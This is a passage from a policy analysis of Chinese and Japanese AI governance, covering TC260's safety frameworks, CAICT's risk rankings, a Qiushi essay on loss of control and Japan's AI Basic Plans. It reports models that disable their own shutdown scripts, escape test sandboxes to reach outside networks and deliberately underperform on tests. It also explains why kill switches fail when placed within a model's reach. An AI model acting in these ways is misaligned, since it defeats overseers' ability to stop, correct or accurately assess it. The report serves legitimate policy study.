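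TC260 names no model or company in the box and relies on other people's reports rather than its own experiments, so the box adds little evidence that such incidents happened. It is much better evidence of what Chinese officials now accept. Version 1.0 included acquiring outside resources in a distant scenario about machines seizing control. Two years later, the same committee treats it as a flaw of present models, in the same section as made-up answers.

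The application risks begin with AI agents. Wen told CCTV News that since late 2025 AI had gone from only answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that what agents do online can now affect the physical world. He said the new version therefore lists agents separately, along with "embodied" AI such as robots. One risk for embodied AI is that a single machine goes out of control and its fault spreads through a group, for example in an automated warehouse.

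The committee covers cyber risks in a separate section. It says AI makes attacks easier to launch, because attackers can give instructions in ordinary language, and makes defences based on fixed rules less effective. These are mostly misuse concerns, but the last entry covers an agent with a legitimate task that may break the rules and attack a computer system on its own initiative. The committee adds that advanced models in tests have completed multi-step simulated attacks, escaped the test environment and connected to outside networks. The risk of an agent acting this way would be the same if a Chinese company had built it for a Chinese client, so it counts as a safety concern.

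The sovereignty concern in version 3.0 is in the section on computing, where TC260 writes that certain countries use technological monopolies and export controls to block the global AI supply chain, creating a risk that they will cut off chips, software, tools and services. Version 1.0 had nearly the same entry, but without "monopolies" and "services". Its opening list of aims also included protecting national sovereignty. The opening of version 3.0 drops that aim and adds one, to study shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Version 3.0 also adds "human survival and development" to the things that regulators should protect promptly.

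One entry covers both concerns by contrasting closed models, whose makers keep the parameters private, with open-source ones. The makers of closed models design the safety mechanisms alone, outsiders can hardly check them, and users cannot adjust them. With open-source models, by contrast, anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can send a fix to every copy. The complaint about closed models is partly about American companies, and ChinaTechNews describes Chinese authorities as wary of closed US models, though a closed Chinese model would be just as hard for an outsider to inspect.

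The second complaint applies to China's own industry. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, notes that Chinese developers promote their open-weight models partly by saying that security teams can inspect and modify them. TC260 doesn't simply repeat this argument, which makes its account of the risk more credible.

### The grading rules and the agent framework

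Appendix 1 of version 3.0 contains the principles for grading risks. The committee summarises the approach among its main principles: grade a system by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, then match the precautions to the grade. In a hypothetical case, a hospital and a game studio run the same model, the hospital to decide which patients need urgent care and the studio to write dialogue. The model is equally intelligent in both places, but the hospital's system would deserve a higher grade because a mistake there could kill someone. The grade would rise again if every hospital in a province adopted the system.

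Grading by these three measures makes sense for products but works poorly for recursive self-improvement. A model that helps design its successor inside a company's laboratory may have no customers and no ordinary field of use. It would then score low on two of the three measures, and its grade would depend almost entirely on how intelligent it is. Russia's ethics code has a similar weakness, because its clause on state control covers only the use of strong AI.

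The committee's own examples raise another difficulty in measuring intelligence. If a model can recognise a test and deliberately do badly, its developer may grade it too low.

Appendix 2 is a risk management framework for agents. It takes up about nine pages, or nearly a fifth of the Chinese text, which is a sign of where the committee's attention went in 2026. The main chapter divides the risks of agents into four kinds:

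| Kind of risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | An agent has more access than it needs, or somebody steals its credentials |
| Reasoning and planning | It misunderstands the user's intention, strays from the task, or an attacker replaces its goal |
| Use of tools | A tool or plug-in that it relies on is malicious, or returns false data |
| Memory | It stores things it shouldn't, or acts on memories that somebody has corrupted |

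Most of these are familiar computer security problems, and a careful company can reduce them with familiar methods, such as giving an agent access to one folder rather than a whole network. The exception is reasoning and planning, where TC260 lists limits in the agent's own design as a cause of problems, along with changes in its surroundings and outside interference. An agent may therefore go wrong without an attacker.

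The revised principle on control shows the same shift. Its official English title is "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control", and its first example of a prominent risk is an agent's behaviour getting out of control. The principle ends by requiring that AI always remain under human control. Loss of control has therefore become a more practical term in the latest text, covering an agent that exceeds its permissions as well as a machine that humanity can no longer stop. Regulators can do far more about agents that exceed their permissions, but a rule that prevents this won't necessarily keep a machine from becoming unstoppable.

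### Which countermeasures are concrete

The countermeasures relevant to loss of control vary widely in how concrete they are. A countermeasure is concrete if an inspector could check whether a company has carried it out.

| Measure | Source | Is it concrete? |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency management and control for AI in key sectors | Version 1.0 | Partly: it names the sectors but not the measures |
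| Registration of systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity | Version 1.0 | Partly: it sets no threshold |
| Kill switches | Version 2.0 | Yes |
| A way to return to an earlier version of a model | Version 2.0 | Yes |
| Logs of a system's operation | Version 2.0 | Yes |
| Laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Version 3.0 | No: these are systems for the state to build |
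| Shared norms for catastrophic risks | Version 3.0 | No: the committee wants to study them |
| Testing by companies, outside bodies and regulators | Officials' account of version 3.0 | Yes as a procedure, but it needs a standard for passing |

Version 1.0 contains almost no measures against the scenario it describes. For ethical risks, it calls for filtering data to prevent discrimination, and for emergency controls on AI in government, critical infrastructure and fields that affect public safety or health. Neither would do much about a system that copies itself. TC260's most promising proposal is to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass a certain threshold, and to require protection throughout their life cycle. Such a register could show the state which laboratories were working on the most capable models. It would also cover systems before they were sold, because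 TC260 counts design, development and testing as part of the life cycle.

Version 2.0 was more practical. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual, with more than 30 measures for the stages from research to use. The kill switches and the rollback mechanism come from this version. Both are useful, but the later text gives reason to doubt the conditions they depend on. A shutdown script is a short program that ends another program. If the developer stores it where the model can edit files, the model can disable it, as TC260 says some models did, so a kill switch has to be out of the model's reach. Rollback works only on copies that the developer controls, so it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

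For version 3.0, officials have put more emphasis on testing. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the text, told CCTV News that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and regulators should review and spot-check them. He also wants testers to change the content and scope of the tests as the technology develops. Three layers of checks are better than one because a company has a reason to pass its own model. But they won't catch a model that conceals its abilities if all three groups use similar tests.

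Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped draft version 3.0, told CCTV News that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for how well safety guardrails work. His remarks suggest that China lacks routine testing of guardrails and does not yet have the means to enforce the constant human control that the committee demands.

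TC260 also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which officials let a company try something new under supervision and tolerate some mistakes, to leave room for innovation. The text also uses "sandbox" in a technical sense, for an isolated computer environment that is supposed to keep a model away from outside systems. Its examples of models that break out refer to this technical kind.

### The space for content, cyber risks and loss of control

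By a rough count, five of the 26 risks in version 1.0 are about content and public opinion, including false information, "cognitive warfare" and personalised feeds that narrow what people see. Six are about hacking and the flaws that attackers exploit, and one is about AI that takes control from people. The phrase "loss of control" also appears in an entry on AI in sectors such as energy and transport, but there it means a system failure caused by improper use or an outside attack. The consultancy Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, described version 1.0 as giving frontier risks substantial treatment. This is fair if the term includes help with weapons and cyberattacks, but too generous if it means only loss of control.

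The share of version 3.0 devoted to loss of control is harder to work out, because elements of the topic are spread across several chapters. Derivative risks, which include loss of control and effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, take up about two of the eleven pages on risk in the Chinese text. Countermeasures for derivative risks get about one page, compared with about three for application risks. Cyber risks have their own section and box.

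These figures understate the committee's interest because they exclude the box on models that resist shutdown and the appendix on agents. They also exclude China's separate content standards for generative AI, which include compulsory test questions. The framework has no comparable requirement that developers show their models can be shut down.

Political content appears even in the technical chapters. TC260 warns that bad training data or attackers who insert malicious instructions may lead a model to produce illegal information. In China, "illegal information" includes political speech that other countries permit.

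### CAICT's lower ranking

Official bodies in China differ in how much weight they give loss of control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has a central role in AI standards and testing. On 24 November 2025, two months after version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, it published a 58-page report that ranks loss of control and self-awareness in AGI as a "medium-low priority". According to AI Safety in China, CAICT ranks risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. The risk from AGI scores very high on severity but low on near-term likelihood and maturity.

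Data leaks by chatbots rank higher, at medium priority. CAICT considers the harm relatively minor, but the technology is mature and leaks are likely. The high-priority category covers serious harms that current systems already cause. CAICT still asks for long-term monitoring of the risk from AGI and technical preparation for it.

This ranking is the best evidence against reading the frameworks as a sign of alarm. A ministry that followed it would spend its money and assign its inspectors to present problems, and leave loss of control to researchers. The reasoning is respectable, because a regulator cannot test for an event that today's systems cannot cause. But waiting until loss of control is likely may leave very little time to act, especially if AI improves in a sudden leap of the kind TC260 described that year.

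CAICT's testing has followed the same priorities. CAICT published detailed work on misuse but nothing equivalent on loss of control. It evaluated 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. People without expertise could get working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7% of the time.

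CAICT's safety benchmark included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI, a newsletter that has translated the first half of the report. But the benchmark update of May 2025 gave results only for hallucination, meaning made-up answers, and ChinAI also found only hallucination results in the part of the report it had read by then. All fifteen models hallucinated more than 10% of the time. CAICT acknowledges that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

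The ranking may already be out of date. CAICT's method would rank a serious risk higher once it appears in existing systems, and by September 2026 TC260 was describing models that disable their own shutdown scripts. Other Chinese evidence also suggests the ranking is outdated. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported from its own monitoring that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In September, days before version 3.0 came out, it reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk.

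The difference may also come partly from the institutions' roles, since the industry ministry promotes companies and the CAC mainly handles security and information. This is an inference, and neither body has presented its view as a reply to the other. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026) may be the most accurate account. It says that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda, but officials had not made up their minds about it.

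### From guidance to rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) called version 2.0 of the framework a "technical document" of the standards committee. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) says "the Chinese government" issued version 3.0, which is loosely true because the CAC guided the work, but can mislead readers about the framework's legal status. The CAC was closer to the drafting of version 3.0 than of version 2.0. China's national computer emergency response team organised the work on version 2.0. For version 3.0, Xinhua names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, along with research institutes and companies.

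Geopolitechs interprets this as a strategy. After its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not hurry to issue more binding law, and instead keeps its influence by updating the framework every year. This lets the regulator change its advice each September as the models change, and a mistake has few consequences. The disadvantage is that no company has to follow the advice on loss of control.

Some of the material has moved into more formal texts. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* reports that plans for technical standards included frontier risks in early 2025. In September 2025, TC260 issued practice guidelines on emergency response, according to *AI Safety in China*. Companies can usually choose whether to follow such texts, unless a law or regulation refers to them.

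The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are closer to the daily work of ministries. ChinaTechNews describes them as the government's attempt to put its principles on human control into practice, with users keeping the authority to decide what an agent does. This is a safeguard against an assistant that spends money or deletes files without permission. But it relies on the agent reporting its actions honestly and stopping when its user objects, neither of which the models did in the incidents that TC260 describes.

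A general AI law would have more force than any of these texts. The State Council, China's cabinet, first announced plans for one in 2023. The legislature's later plans were vaguer, and by the end of 2025 AI Safety in China concluded that lawmakers did not regard a comprehensive law as urgent. Lawmakers meanwhile added AI provisions to existing law. Scholars continued to write their own drafts, and Concordia AI covered another set of expert proposals in October 2026.

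Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led one of the earlier drafts, has made the proposal that deals most directly with loss of control. He argues that China cannot develop AI first and regulate it later, and that once a comprehensive law is in place, the State Council should also have a "safety valve", the power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. He cites warnings from leading scientists that misaligned superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people and with the wrong goals, could threaten human survival. He also wants strict conditions on the power to prevent abuse. Unlike a voluntary framework, the power would let the state stop a project against the developer's wishes, even while the system was still in the laboratory. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the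 country needs a comprehensive law.

The official position became firmer on 3 November 2026, when China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The agency also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If those standards are binding and cover research and development, they would apply to the stage where recursive self-improvement would happen.

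## China's leaders and Party press on general AI and human control

Chinese leaders and Party journals address officials, the public and foreign governments, while TC260 writes its frameworks for companies, testers and regulators. The leaders' and journals' statements seldom explain how a system might escape its operators, but ministries take their priorities from them. From 2017, these statements mostly presented general AI as something for China to develop. Warnings about losing control of AI came later, and the starkest is one sentence in a Party journal of November 2026.

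### General AI as a goal

Under the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was also to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that the "core smart economy industries" had reached at least that value, so China may have met this target four years early, if officials still count the same industries.

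The 2017 plan mentions general AI briefly, in a list of topics for basic research. It expresses more concern about China's weakness in original research, core algorithms and high-end chips. It calls for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable", and lists possible harm to jobs, privacy, law and ethics. It comes closest to discussing loss of control when it calls for the study of "robot alienation" (机器人异化) as a problem that all countries share. "Alienation" (异化) is a Marxist term for when things people make turn against them.

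The Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Party, took up general AI in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In its one sentence on the subject, the Politburo called for attaching importance to developing general AI, building an environment for innovation, and attaching importance to preventing risks, which it didn't name.

It is also unclear what the Politburo meant by general AI, because the Chinese *tongyong* means "general" or "general-purpose", and Chinese writers use it for technologies such as electricity as well as for AGI. The Politburo could have meant machines that match people at most intellectual work, or large models that companies can adapt to many jobs. The second was the more pressing subject for the government in 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. More recently, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from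 WAIC 2026*, found that Chinese laboratories define AGI in practical terms, as AI "smart enough to do human work", and regard it as one long-term goal among several.

The 15th Five-Year Plan sets China's national priorities for 2026 to 2030. Shortly before it took effect, Xi described AI to his ministers as an "epoch-making" transformation, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026). The plan's outline seems more practical, judging by the passages that Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University in Beijing, cites in his contribution to *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a feature in a Party magazine. The planners want China to draw on its plentiful data, complete industrial system and wide range of uses for AI, to build infrastructure somewhat ahead of demand, and to extend the "AI Plus" campaign.

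AI Plus is the government's effort to use AI throughout the economy and the state. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, lists its six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. General AI is not one of them, and the two passages Yang quotes about AI Plus don't mention it either. The term may appear elsewhere in the outline, but these passages fit a programme aimed more at wide use than at a single breakthrough.

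Yang gives much more attention to self-reliance. He writes that China still depends on others for high-end training chips and that foreign companies dominate the main deep-learning frameworks. The 2017 document contains similar complaints. He wants a path for AI that is "independent and controllable" (自主可控). Here "controllable" means that China should control the technology.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

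Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony*, 2026). His speech there is unusually good evidence of his own wording, because his fullest earlier remarks on AI came at closed Politburo study sessions. Outsiders saw only summaries of those remarks, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech.

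Xi (2026) devoted the second of his four points in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* to risk. He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, he said that AI was advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments therefore had to keep refining their measures to "forestall loss of control".

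Arcesati calls this his first known mention of loss of control over AI in particular. In January he had raised the danger at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. Chinese diplomats had warned of it earlier, so the main novelty in 2026 was the speaker's rank. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, quotes a July 2023 statement by China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun. Zhang compared unregulated AI to "a runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

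MIRI describes Xi as warning that AI could escape human control. That is a fair inference, since measures against something impossible would be unnecessary, but Xi was less explicit. He gave no scenario or example, and the official English text does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Arcesati doubts that the speech proves any concern about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. She sees one hint of such concern in Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks, the terms that TC260 uses.

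Translation also affects the speech's meaning in English. Early on, Xi asked how to protect *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English version uses "security", while the newsletter Sinocism's bilingual version, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), uses "safety". "Safety" suits the question better, because Xi had just asked how people should live with machines that begin to think.

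Xi's sentence on human control counts as a safety concern under the ownership test, but in the next sentence he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. In *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Ng and Chan (2026) interpreted this as a rebuke to the United States for its curbs on sharing technology. Xi's request is a sovereignty concern, like Russia's complaint about sanctions. His third point, that AI should not erode the uniqueness of different cultures, is also about ownership and resembles Putin's idea of worldview sovereignty. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, doubts that Beijing would extend this cultural principle to Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own data to depend less on Chinese models.

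Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks or mention it only dutifully. In Shanghai, Xi made it the second of his four points, and a few days earlier he had discussed it at some length at a science conference. Yet he also praised open source, despite the risks that TC260 sees in it. Xi wants firm control over AI but isn't asking for slow development. He compared AI to a "fine steed" that should gallop with both speed and stability.

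### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") printed an essay by Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to deal with the practical challenges of governing AI globally"). The byline gives no post or institution. Party outlets sometimes use pen names for articles that express an editorial line, so Qing Yuan may be a person or a group of editors.

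Four claims in the essay bear on human control, and Qing Yuan doesn't make them all with the same confidence.

- Advanced autonomous agents have *already* shown complex features of continuous self-evolution (持续自我进化), and older methods of assessment can't easily predict the limits of what they can do.
- There are *already* signs of frontier models breaking away from human constraint (脱离人类约束).
- During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI *may* develop goals that differ from what people expect.
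- Major risks that threaten human survival *may even* arise.

Qing Yuan makes the last three claims in one sentence and introduces them as "more alarming" than the deepfakes, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons described just before. The first claim comes a paragraph earlier, where Qing Yuan uses it to argue that regulators are trying to govern a technology that keeps changing. The essay gives no example of an agent that evolves by itself or a model that breaks away. Two months earlier, TC260 had described such models based on industry reports, so Qing Yuan may have had those incidents in mind.

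The phrase 智能爆发 is the hardest to translate. In English, "intelligence explosion" usually means runaway recursive self-improvement. Chinese writers on that theory often use 智能爆炸, in which 爆炸 is the ordinary word for a bomb going off. Qing Yuan uses 爆发, which can also mean an outbreak or a sudden surge. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take the phrase as a looser "intelligence burst". On that reading, Qing Yuan could be describing the present boom in AI. The earlier remark about self-evolving agents favours the runaway reading, but Qing Yuan never connects that remark to 智能爆发. The threat to survival is the same in both translations, but they differ on whether people would face it only after a runaway process or in the course of the progress they already see.

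The essay is mostly about other things. Its first two parts contain eight complaints about AI and the way countries govern it.

| Complaint | Qing Yuan's evidence or explanation | Label under the ownership test |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps changing | Self-evolving agents | Safety |
| Risks cross borders | Fake recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons, models that break away | Misuse and safety |
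| The development gap is widening | A few rich countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of venture capital | Sovereignty |
| Countries disagree about values | Rich countries start from individual rights, developing ones also weigh the public interest | Neither |
| Rules come too slowly | The same flaw in open-source models hurt companies in dozens of countries | Safety in a broad sense |
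| Too many forums overlap | The United Nations struggles to coordinate them | Neither |
| Agreements have little effect | Countries lack common standards for audits, data and grading risks | Neither |
| Great powers compete | Export controls and exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations | Sovereignty |

Qing Yuan attributes the figures on the development gap to the World Bank. They reflect a concern about other countries' sovereignty, since China has plenty of models and start-ups of its own. The complaint about export controls concerns China more directly. Qing Yuan says "certain countries" have split the global supply chain and damaged trust between major powers, making it harder to cooperate on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

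Under that argument, the controls are a safety concern as well as a sovereignty concern, because they hinder joint management of dangerous AI in addition to keeping chips from China. In Shanghai, several people in the Chinese industry made a similar case to Graylin and colleagues, arguing that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. The argument is convenient for Beijing, and it may also be partly true, since thorough testing takes computing power. But a laboratory with more chips could instead use them for a bigger model.

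The third part of Qing Yuan's essay proposes remedies and is much tamer than what comes before. The passage on human control follows Xi's Shanghai speech almost phrase by phrase, from the inherent and secondary risks to the objection about overstretching national security. Qing Yuan adds safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, but does not say where they should lie. Qing Yuan also wants to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and does not call for a pause or a slower pace.

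Because rival blocs can't agree on everything soon, Qing Yuan suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. The list does not include frontier models that escape constraint. A government that took the survival warning literally would be unlikely to postpone that problem until countries had built trust on easier subjects, though diplomats might reply that they have to start with what the other side is willing to discuss.

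Most of the essay's remedies come from Xi, but the survival warning is one of the few parts that don't. On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website reissued the first part of the essay as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) and left the warning's wording unchanged. This shorter version omits the complaint about export controls and all the remedies, so the warning is more prominent than in the original.

### A tool without a mind

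Five months earlier, *Qiushi*'s website had carried a very different view from Yang Jianlei. His article came from *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister magazine, whose editors had invited three scholars to discuss AI for readers' reference. It therefore has less authority than an essay in *Qiushi* itself, and Yang signed it as a professor.

Yang describes AI as a statistical system that runs on algorithms, computing power and data, not as "digital life" or an all-powerful black box. In Marxist terms, he sees it as a new tool of production that imitates intelligent behaviour without independent consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility. He thinks that both panic about machines replacing people and blind worship of algorithms cloud judgement and could lead China into strategic errors.

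This differs from Qing Yuan more in tone than in content. A chess program can work toward winning without having a mind, so Yang's denial that AI has a mind doesn't answer the worry about unexpected goals. He also describes machines changing from passive tools into "actively collaborating agents" that perceive and decide, which makes "tool" a looser term than he intends.

Yang's main concern is sovereignty. Most of the article is about chips, software and data, and how China can use its factories and electricity to make up for what it lacks. China would have much less need for his strategy if it already owned the best technology. He also calls for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the official formula that Xi used a month later, but only as one part of a plan for growth.

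Wang Xiaowei, the scholar who follows him in the feature, has a third idea of control. Wang worries that people who hand writing, programming and judgement to machines will lose those abilities and their role as decision-makers, even if the machines never rebel. Arcesati noticed a similar theme in another essay, about preserving human judgement and power, which the Party's theory journal published the day before Xi's speech. A Party writer who calls for AI to stay under human control may therefore want better education as much as a way to shut systems down. The worry would apply equally to a Chinese chatbot, so it is a safety concern in a broad sense, though not what engineers mean by loss of control.

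### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main intelligence and secret police agency. In September 2026 he published an article on AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, one day before the regulator released version 3.0 of TC260's framework. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) and *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026) together describe the six risks he identified.

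| Risk | Chen's concern | Label under the ownership test |
|---|---|---|
| Political | "Hostile forces" use generative AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict | Misuse and political content |
| Cyber | AI finds weaknesses and builds malicious software faster | Misuse |
| Espionage and data leaks | Foreign agencies gather data, and Chinese users type secrets into foreign products | Misuse for spying, sovereignty for leaks |
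| Technology controls | Foreign restrictions and monopolies hold back innovation | Sovereignty |
| Social governance | Algorithms make decisions, and AI develops faster than law and ethics | Safety in a broad sense |
| Military | Algorithms increasingly decide how accurate and effective strikes are | Unclear |

Chen listed six dangers and put the one to China's political system first. His list omits a machine that escapes everyone's control, which version 3.0 covers. The two texts have different purposes. As an intelligence minister, Chen thinks about adversaries, and in most of his examples a foreign government, a hacker or a careless user does the damage.

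The best-known part of the article names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen's concern is mainly misuse, since some countries and organisations could use such models against Chinese infrastructure, but he didn't accuse anyone of using either model against China. Martin notes that days earlier Anthropic had reported on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for software flaws, and that two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

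Chen recommended both tighter control of AI and further development of it. He asked for a platform to monitor AI risks, stricter security reviews and laws that cover research and development as well as use. These measures could help prevent loss of control, though that isn't why he wants them. He also asked for more work on Chinese chips and software, and in Cowhig's translation he presents innovation as the driving force of policy and security as its baseline. Rao (2026) observed in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Beijing was warning about AI while dismissing American calls to slow down.

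### How to read the survival warning

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, calls the *Qiushi* sentence the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The idea itself was not new to Chinese readers. According to MIRI, Zeng Yi, an AI scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke of possible human extinction at a UN Security Council briefing. In January 2026 he discussed superintelligence with a commentator in People's Daily's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026). According to Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), the Party-owned Global Times relayed an American report in September in which three Anthropic researchers warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Those opinions were attributed to a named scientist or to foreigners, whereas *Qiushi* printed the idea without attributing it to anyone else.

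Sheehan's claim is about language, and it is compatible with a more cautious view that jacquesthibs describes. On that view, the sentence expresses the journal's own position and doesn't signal a change of policy, since Qing Yuan never asks anyone to slow down. This fits what Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai in July, which was that Chinese regulators were still concentrating on information security and political content, and that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention. Graylin expected proposals about loss of control to get little support in Beijing. But all this was four months before the essay and two months before version 3.0.

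The third reading is that safety language serves diplomacy. Lu told DigiChina that as Chinese models approach the frontier, Beijing has more reason to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns, but she left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic". The essay's timing supports this reading. Xi met Donald Trump three days after *Qiushi* published it, and the next exchange was due by November in the US–China dialogue described in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Beijing had already responded politely when Trump replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in September. The Foreign Ministry said it "attaches importance" to the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

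Two points count against a purely diplomatic reading of the warning. *Qiushi* is written in Chinese for Party members, and a government that mainly wanted to impress foreigners would more naturally publish a speech in English, as Xi's officials did with his Shanghai address. The editors also repeated the warning eight days after the meeting with Trump, too late to help prepare for it. Neither point is decisive, since foreign analysts read *Qiushi* closely and the talks with Washington continue.

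The second reading best fits the present evidence. The sentence looks deliberate, and it makes it politically safer for officials and scholars to discuss a threat to human survival without using American terms. But no leader has repeated it, and Qing Yuan attached no new measure to it. Later events could change this judgement, because the readings lead to different expectations.

| Evidence to look for | If policy is changing | If it is the journal's own view | If it serves diplomacy |
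|---|---|---|---|
| Xi or the Politburo mentions a threat to human survival | Yes, including at closed meetings in China | No | Yes, mostly before foreign audiences |
| Binding rules require tests for loss of control | Yes, also for models still in the laboratory | No | Only if another country does the same |
| Officials pay for such tests and check the results | Yes | Little change | Little change |
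| Talks with Washington break down | The warnings continue | The warnings continue in journals | The warnings fade |

The last row distinguishes diplomacy from the other two readings but doesn't distinguish those two from each other, so rules and budgets are the better guide to policy. Even these can be misread. Arcesati mentions reports that China may restrict foreign access to its most capable models. If a company could still train and use the same model freely inside China, such a rule would protect Chinese know-how, even though it might look like a precaution against dangerous AI. A rule requiring developers to show, before anyone uses a model, that they can shut it down would be much stronger evidence of a safety concern.

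## Japan: AI sovereignty, agentic AI and the Hiroshima Process

Japan's Cabinet adopted the country's first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025 and a second on 14 July 2026. The AI law that parliament passed in May 2025 requires such a plan. The plan directs ministries rather than companies. It has a force that TC260's three frameworks lack, because it assigns nearly every measure to named ministries, and a headquarters made up of the prime minister and the whole Cabinet follows up on the work.

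Both plans are mainly about getting Japanese people and companies to use AI. Draft guidelines from 2017 and the code of conduct that the G7 adopted in 2023, when Japan chaired the group, are better sources for official Japanese thinking on systems that escape human control.

### From the first plan to the second

Japan's first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2025) was a response to falling behind. It says that Japanese people make little use of AI at work or at home, and that even some smaller economies invest more in it than Japan does. The plan aims to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It lists the risks of AI in a single sentence, then says that these risks make the public anxious and that the government has to dispel the anxiety if people are to try the technology. Russia's strategy similarly treats distrust as an obstacle to adoption.

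*Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), from the Cabinet Office, responds to agentic AI. It describes AI as changing from a tool that helps people draft documents into one that can make and carry out decisions for a whole organisation. According to the plan, agents are starting to run entire operations in industry, government and even national security, and a country's economic and military strength now depends on how well it uses them. The plan also acknowledges that the gap between Japan and faster-growing countries, in both AI use and private investment, had widened by 2025.

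| Subject | First plan, December 2025 | Second plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | One of several new technologies | The main theme |
| AI that helps to build AI | Not mentioned | Already possible |
| Dependence on others | Japan should secure "autonomy and indispensability" | "AI Sovereignty" becomes a named goal |
| Terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | A task for the police and other agencies |
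| AI Safety Institute | Double the staff at once | More staff, but no figure |

### "AI creating AI"

The second plan comes closest to describing recursive self-improvement in a list of recent advances, which it presents as if AI were growing up. It says AI has gained a stronger "thinking ability" from progress in reasoning, and "eyes and ears" from models that handle images and sound. It also says "AI creating AI" has become possible through the practical use of AI coding, meaning models that write software.

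That is a modest version of the idea. A model that writes training code for its successor does part of the work of building it, but people may still choose the goals, run the training and check the results. The document doesn't discuss whether the successor would be better at building the next model, which would make the process recursive.

They don't treat it as a danger either. A few paragraphs later, they argue that because AI now learns, thinks and creates by itself, skill in building models is no longer enough. They list control, management and policies that keep AI safe among the national capacities Japan has to build up, along with computing power, electricity, trained people and data.

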